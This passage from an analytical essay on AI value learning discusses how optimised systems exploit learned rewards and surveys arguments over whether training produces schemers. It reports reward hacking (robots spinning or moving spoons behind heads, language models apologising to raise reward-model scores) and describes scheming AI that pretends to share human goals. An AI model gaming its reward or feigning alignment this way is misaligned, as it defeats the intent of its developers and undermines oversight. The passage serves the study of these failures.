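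Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss can be much larger if the neglected attributes can fall far below zero. They prove that the loss has no limit when gains in some attributes can't indefinitely make up for losses in another.

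### What reduces the number of best worlds

The result of 2^n − 1 best worlds depends on assumptions that often fail. An AI may be unable to set some features separately because it cannot break the mechanism that connects them. If 30 features form six unbreakable blocks of five, only 63 best worlds remain. Similarly, some of the four functions in the earlier definitions of death can't last without others. If an AI has to keep patients alive as cheaply as possible, the 15 possible subsets of required functions therefore have only five best outcomes. A more capable system might be able to break links that doctors can't.

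It also helps when producing the features together takes fewer resources than faking them separately. Suppose an AI can fake any of 30 signs of happiness using one unit of resources each, or use 9.5 units to make a person really happy, which produces all 30 signs. Real happiness then takes fewer resources for any candidate that requires ten or more signs. About 98% of the candidates do, and they all share one best world. The other 2%, about 23 million candidates, each have a different fake as their best world. With 100 signs and the same resource requirements, there are about two trillion fake best worlds, which is a lot but far fewer than the 1.3 × 10^30 candidates. The number of fake best worlds grows polynomially with the number of signs as long as real happiness takes 9.5 times the resources of faking one sign.

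Trained systems are most likely to learn candidates that require only a few signs. The image classifiers that learned colour and ignored shape would belong to the 2%. Requiring many signs of happiness makes faking less attractive, but only if the system has learned to require them.

If the extra features use no resources, an AI has no reason to remove them, and one that leaves alone whatever doesn't affect its objective will preserve most of the old combinations. In practice, nearly everything uses some time, energy or attention, so an AI that optimises very hard will eventually divert those resources to other uses.

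Finally, an AI may have too little power to build the world it rates highest. If it can produce at most three of 30 features, it can satisfy only 4,525 of the billion candidates. This limit applies to most current systems, but it weakens as they become more capable. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, total utility rises at first because the robot hasn't yet taken much from the neglected attributes. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a goal is complete.

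### Rewards learned from preferences

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens when a system optimises a learned reward. A small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts at a simulated robot task. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so the researchers could measure the results exactly. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

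| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot that performed badly scored higher on the learned reward, so poor training of the robot wasn't the cause. The error was in the goal, which the robot pursued effectively. This differs from the earlier example of a car that brakes in response to its own dashboard light.

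The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the attempts in the data, the spoon approached from the front, where moving it further back always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward was therefore higher when the spoon was further back, rather than when it was closer to the mouth.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High speed correlated only slightly with reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. But the arm could spin much faster than in any training example, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else. A feature that correlates only weakly with the value can therefore dominate the result if it is easy to push to an extreme.

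Removing irrelevant features such as speed helped the reaching robot a lot, but it did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was part of the true task. When a relevant feature, the food, was hidden from the learned reward, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. These were small networks and simple simulated tasks, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mechanisms appear in later work.

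*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and compares it with the video game CoinRun. The coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a trained system can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

### Reward models under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the breakdown of correlation in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars drive as people normally do. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

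In "Correlated Proxies", Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found reward hacking in four realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, and RLHF. In each one, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but optimisation broke the correlation and the true reward fell below its level under the base policy. A penalty for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches prevented this and still allowed some improvement. Their theory requires a smaller penalty when the original correlation is stronger, so a stronger correlation gives a system more room to optimise safely.

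Reward models for language also learn features that can raise the score without making an answer better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to raise its score by apologising, and kept doing so until training collapsed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names length and style as other such features. It tries to remove their influence, so that changing only the length of an answer would leave its score unchanged.

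More thorough judging doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring consistently do better on validation tests than those that score immediately. But this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model trains against them. As with the robots, accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't reliably predict what optimisation will find.

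The survey's further conclusion, that optimisation systematically pushes a model towards changes that the reward model can't detect, is too strong as a general claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising for its scores does no harm. Depending on the reward model's errors, true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

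Whether optimisation breaks the correlations depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that it can easily produce. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises this by dividing the reward into a true part and a spurious feature. The effect of training then depends on how the spurious feature varies with the true quality of the original model's answers. The paper constructs an example in which the reward predicts quality during training but RLHF still lowers the share of acceptable answers.

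*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes a case, reported by Wahi in 2026, in which a change to a system's instructions raised the measured agreement between its explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had imitated the expected wording, but its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

Developers can retrain a reward model on new human feedback once a language model has found its weaknesses. The 2026 survey reports that this slows the decline in quality, but each further round helps less. This is consistent with the argument that optimisation targets the features that are easiest to exploit, since correcting one leaves the next easiest available. The research doesn't show how many such features there are, because it measures changes in quality, not the number of different behaviours that optimisation finds.

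## Does a large number of remaining candidates matter?

Even if correlation and causal structure rule out most combinations, a long list of features usually leaves more candidates than anyone could check. Armstrong and his interviewer Daniel Filan disagreed on AXRP about how much this matters. Armstrong said that the space of possible extrapolations keeps growing but the space of "useful and acceptable" ones does not, and that he only needs to find some of those.

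He compared the problem with physics, where adding atoms to a room makes the number of possible arrangements grow very quickly, but physicists cope by simplifying and using statistics. The comparison holds only in part. Statistics work for a gas because nearly all arrangements of its atoms produce the same pressure and temperature, so it doesn't matter which one is real. Candidates for a value are like that only if nearly all of them recommend much the same actions, and they may not, since an AI that can set features directly might build a different world for each candidate.

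### A value that reverses at block N

Filan's counterexample was a candidate that reverses a value, such as his wish for a high bank balance, once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches some length, say N blocks. Until then, "always high" and "high until N blocks, then low" both fit everything he has said or done.

Correlation cannot exclude the second candidate. The feature "the chain has at least N blocks" has been absent from every situation so far, so there are no correlations with it to learn. Even if the signs of happiness always occur together, before and after N, there are still four combinations, because the signs can be present or absent in each period. People have labelled only the two before N. Each of the two after N could be good or bad, which leaves four candidates. One keeps the value, one reverses it, one counts everything after N as good, and one counts everything after N as bad.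 If the rule can change every day, a year allows 4^365 candidates, a number with 220 digits. Unlabelled data from before N don't help, because all the candidates assign the same values there.

The example is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally. But the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

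Banning concepts that mention a time doesn't solve the problem, because whether a concept mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Suppose we also define "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of grue. Someone who grew up with those two words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person green mentions a time. A ban would also exclude useful concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which can appear in good cosmology. Values can depend on dates too, since many people want their savings to grow until they retire and are happy to see them shrink afterwards.

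Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When "green" and "grue" both fit the evidence, people choose "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. A trained network may generalize differently.

The puzzle is also harder for values than for emeralds. After t, anyone can look at a new emerald and see whether it is blue. But looking at a bank balance after block N doesn't show whether a high balance is still good, so someone has to say whether it is.

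### Reasons to ignore the reversal

A rule with a reversal is more complicated than one without. Armstrong mentioned this but said he wasn't counting on it. In the blockchain example, the added complexity counts against reversals more than he suggested. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight, describing the blockchain and the reversal takes 30 bits, and specifying one of the next million lengths takes another 20. All million reversals together then have about a billionth of the weight of the plain value. Even if the value can reverse any number of times, which allows about 2^1,000,000 candidates, their total weight stays below two billionths of the plain value's.

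Simplicity is much less help in choosing between happiness and smiles. "Good means a smile" is a simple rule, while Armstrong thinks human values are extremely complex. A strong preference for simple rules would therefore also count against the right candidate. The number of bits also depends on the language, so a system that already has a short term for the length of the blockchain would need fewer than 30.

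Armstrong relied more on the lack of any sign of a reversal. Someone who was going to want a low balance after a certain date would probably have said so, or talked about cashing out. If nothing relevant has changed, he would ignore the possibility of a reversal, as people ignore "grue" when they think about emeralds. Filan objected that something has changed, because the blockchain got longer, and asked how a system would know that this change isn't relevant.

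People's silence is good evidence only if they would have spoken up. Retirement meets this condition because people know about it in advance and plan for it. But nobody in 1900 had said what they thought about a patient on a ventilator whose brainstem had failed. Filan contrasted a longer blockchain with a change that turns off everyone's consciousness. Neither appears in any past example, so a system that looks only for past signs of a reversal would treat them alike. Armstrong answered that human judgement is very clear about which one is relevant.

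He wanted the system to use that judgement. If you asked people whether their values should reverse when the blockchain gets longer, they would tend to say no. A preference like this about one's own values is called a meta-preference, and a single one can rule out reversals at every chain length. But people have expressed their meta-preferences only at past lengths, so what they said also fits a version of "my values should not reverse" that itself reverses when the chain gets longer. Ruling out that version requires either another preference or a bias built into the learner.

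Developers could supply the bias by hand. Armstrong suggested scoring candidates on several criteria together, such as simplicity, fit with meta-preferences and not reversing at random. He also hoped for a formula that defines wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its own reward. He put the odds that such a formula exists at 40%. When Filan asked what "not reversing at random" would mean in a program, Armstrong turned to averaging.

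### Mixing the candidates

A system could act on several candidates at once. Armstrong's example of a cautious mixture is the sum of the logarithms of their values. Logarithms rise steeply at low values and slowly at high ones, so raising the lowest value increases the sum most. He thinks this suits people, whose preferences tend to have diminishing returns. Nobody has settled how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers people might give lead to a world with both art and living people.

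The number of candidates matters for such a mixture only if they compete. If each of a billion candidates requires some subset of 30 features, a world with all 30 satisfies every candidate. If instead each candidate requires a different use of the same resources, and its value is proportional to the share it gets, then with equal weights the best mixture of m candidates gives each a share of 1/m. With two candidates, happy people and videos of happy people, half the resources go to happy people, but with a billion candidates the right one gets almost nothing. With unequal weights, each candidate's share equals its weight, so a billion extra candidates do little harm if their combined weight is small.

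Mixing fails when candidates are directly opposed. After block N, a high balance for Filan is good under one candidate and bad under the other, so no outcome is good under both. He pointed out that the average of X and −X is zero, which would leave the system indifferent. Adding logarithms doesn't work either, because X and −X cannot both be positive and a negative number has no real logarithm.

Armstrong conceded that cautious mixing doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and called the method a placeholder. Human flourishing combines easily with a goal of making paperclips, since a system can produce more of both, but not with a goal of causing extreme suffering.

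He still expected most reversals to cancel out, because for each candidate that reverses a value there is another that doubles its strength, and no reason to prefer either. But doubling is too small to balance a reversal. If the value normally has a strength of 1, doubling it balances a drop to zero, while balancing a reversal to −1 requires tripling it.

The choice of pairs matters more than this detail. Departures that are symmetrical around 1 average out to the original value, but the average is zero if every candidate is paired with its own reverse. The past data don't favour either pairing, and Armstrong agreed that the problem was just like the ordinary problem of induction. He appealed to a prior (the weights the system assigns before it sees the data) based on simplicity and on the fact that no other part of human values reverses in this way. If such a prior gives all the reversals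 together a weight of one billionth, averaging weakens the value by only two billionths. But in that case the prior makes the reversals harmless, and averaging contributes very little.

### From number to probability

If the candidates' weights matter more than their number, a count of candidates cannot by itself show that a system will probably learn the wrong value. Belrose and Pope (2024) make a similar argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument, set out in a report by Joe Carlsmith, that AI systems may learn to scheme, pretending to share people's goals while pursuing others. According to that argument, far more goals would lead a system to scheme than would not, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

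Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions are useless on new problems, but the network generalised. Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly, since researchers have deliberately trained some networks that fit the training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on anything else.

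In their view, the mistake is to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, because the result then depends on how someone divides them up. The count of required subsets has this problem. A smile, the words "I am happy" and a click give seven candidates. Describing the smile as two features, the mouth and the eyes, raises the count to 15. But describing faces more carefully cannot lower the chance that a system learns "good means the words" from one in seven to one in 15.

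*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the same problem with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random line drawn across a circle from edge to edge is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

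One commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of spreading probability over possible goals leaves very little for the ones people want. The essay's author gave a counterexample from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs without much difficulty. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, which seems right when we know very little about how a system was selected.

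Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Many more programs implement a simple function than a complicated one, because a short program leaves room for irrelevant code. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise. It also makes the counting argument and the simplicity argument two versions of the same argument, so the question becomes whether the value people want is one of the simple ones.

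The addition experiment is weaker evidence about values than it looks, because the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The network trained on coloured digits generalised badly when colour and shape were no longer correlated. However, a commenter reports that in the video game CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to stop the system from learning to run to the right. An enormous number of strange rules also fitted those episodes, but the system didn't learn them.

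Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is always a fact about which candidate a system has learned. They discuss a frog that snaps at flies. If the small black dots around it are nearly always flies, its behaviour doesn't show whether it is after flies or black dots. They think a system that behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice". This amounts to merging candidates that never disagree, which is reasonable for a frog, but a powerful AI can change which situations are likely.

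### How many questions would people have to answer?

A billion remaining candidates matter little if people can eliminate nearly all of them in half an hour. The numbers below are derived from the definitions, not taken from a published source. If the judgment of a case depends on whether it has every feature in a required subset of the n features, people can identify that subset by judging n cases, each missing a different feature. No method can guarantee success with fewer judgments, because a yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates.

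| Rules allowed as candidates, with 30 features | Questions needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three features are required | 15 at most | 15 minutes |
| A required subset decides | 30 | 30 minutes |
| Adding a feature never makes a good case bad | At least 155 million | At least 295 years |
| Any rule over combinations | 1.07 billion | About 2,040 years |

The first row needs the fewest questions because people can narrow down the group by removing half the features at once. The third row shows that a sensible-sounding restriction isn't always enough. In the last row, every unlabelled combination needs its own question. The form of the value therefore affects the number of questions needed far more than the number of candidates does.

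All this assumes reliable answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is 21%. Asking every question five times and taking the majority answer raises that to 97%, but requires 150 questions instead of 30. It also works only if the mistakes are independent. Repeating a question doesn't help if everyone misjudges the case in the same way.

The stronger the correlation, the less often the candidates disagree, so test cases are harder to find and it takes longer to learn which candidate is right. In the earlier population of 30 features that copy a hidden bit with 5% errors, about one person in 177 lacks only the smile. A system that waits for such people would need to see about 700 people on average to meet all 30 kinds, each lacking a different single feature. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need about 8,200 people, and at one in a million, about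 eight million. If the correlation is perfect, someone has to construct or describe the cases.

Filan noted that nobody can fully simulate a world with a longer blockchain, because producing the extra blocks takes too much computation. Armstrong replied that he understood the description perfectly well without a simulation. The description is enough in this case because the missing details don't matter. For a new kind of mind or a new medical condition, people may not know which details they need.

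Unfamiliar cases are also hard to judge. Armstrong observed that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. If many Neanderthals were still alive, he said, the concept would be more complicated, since they might not value some of the things we do. The gap between humans and other species has kept such cases from arising, so people have had no practice deciding them. Armstrong also raised the option of not allowing such borderline cases to exist.

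He regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems, and thinks a bigger challenge is ensuring that the candidates include the right extrapolation. Asking people about a list of features cannot reveal one that is missing, and correlation can keep a feature off the list. Goodman found an early example in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method, which tries to recover colours using only the similarities between experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if green occurs only in experiences that also contain black, the method finds black but misses green. Similarly, a system might never pick out "nobody forced this person" as a feature if it had only seen it together with a smile. People could then answer all 30 questions correctly without being asked about force.
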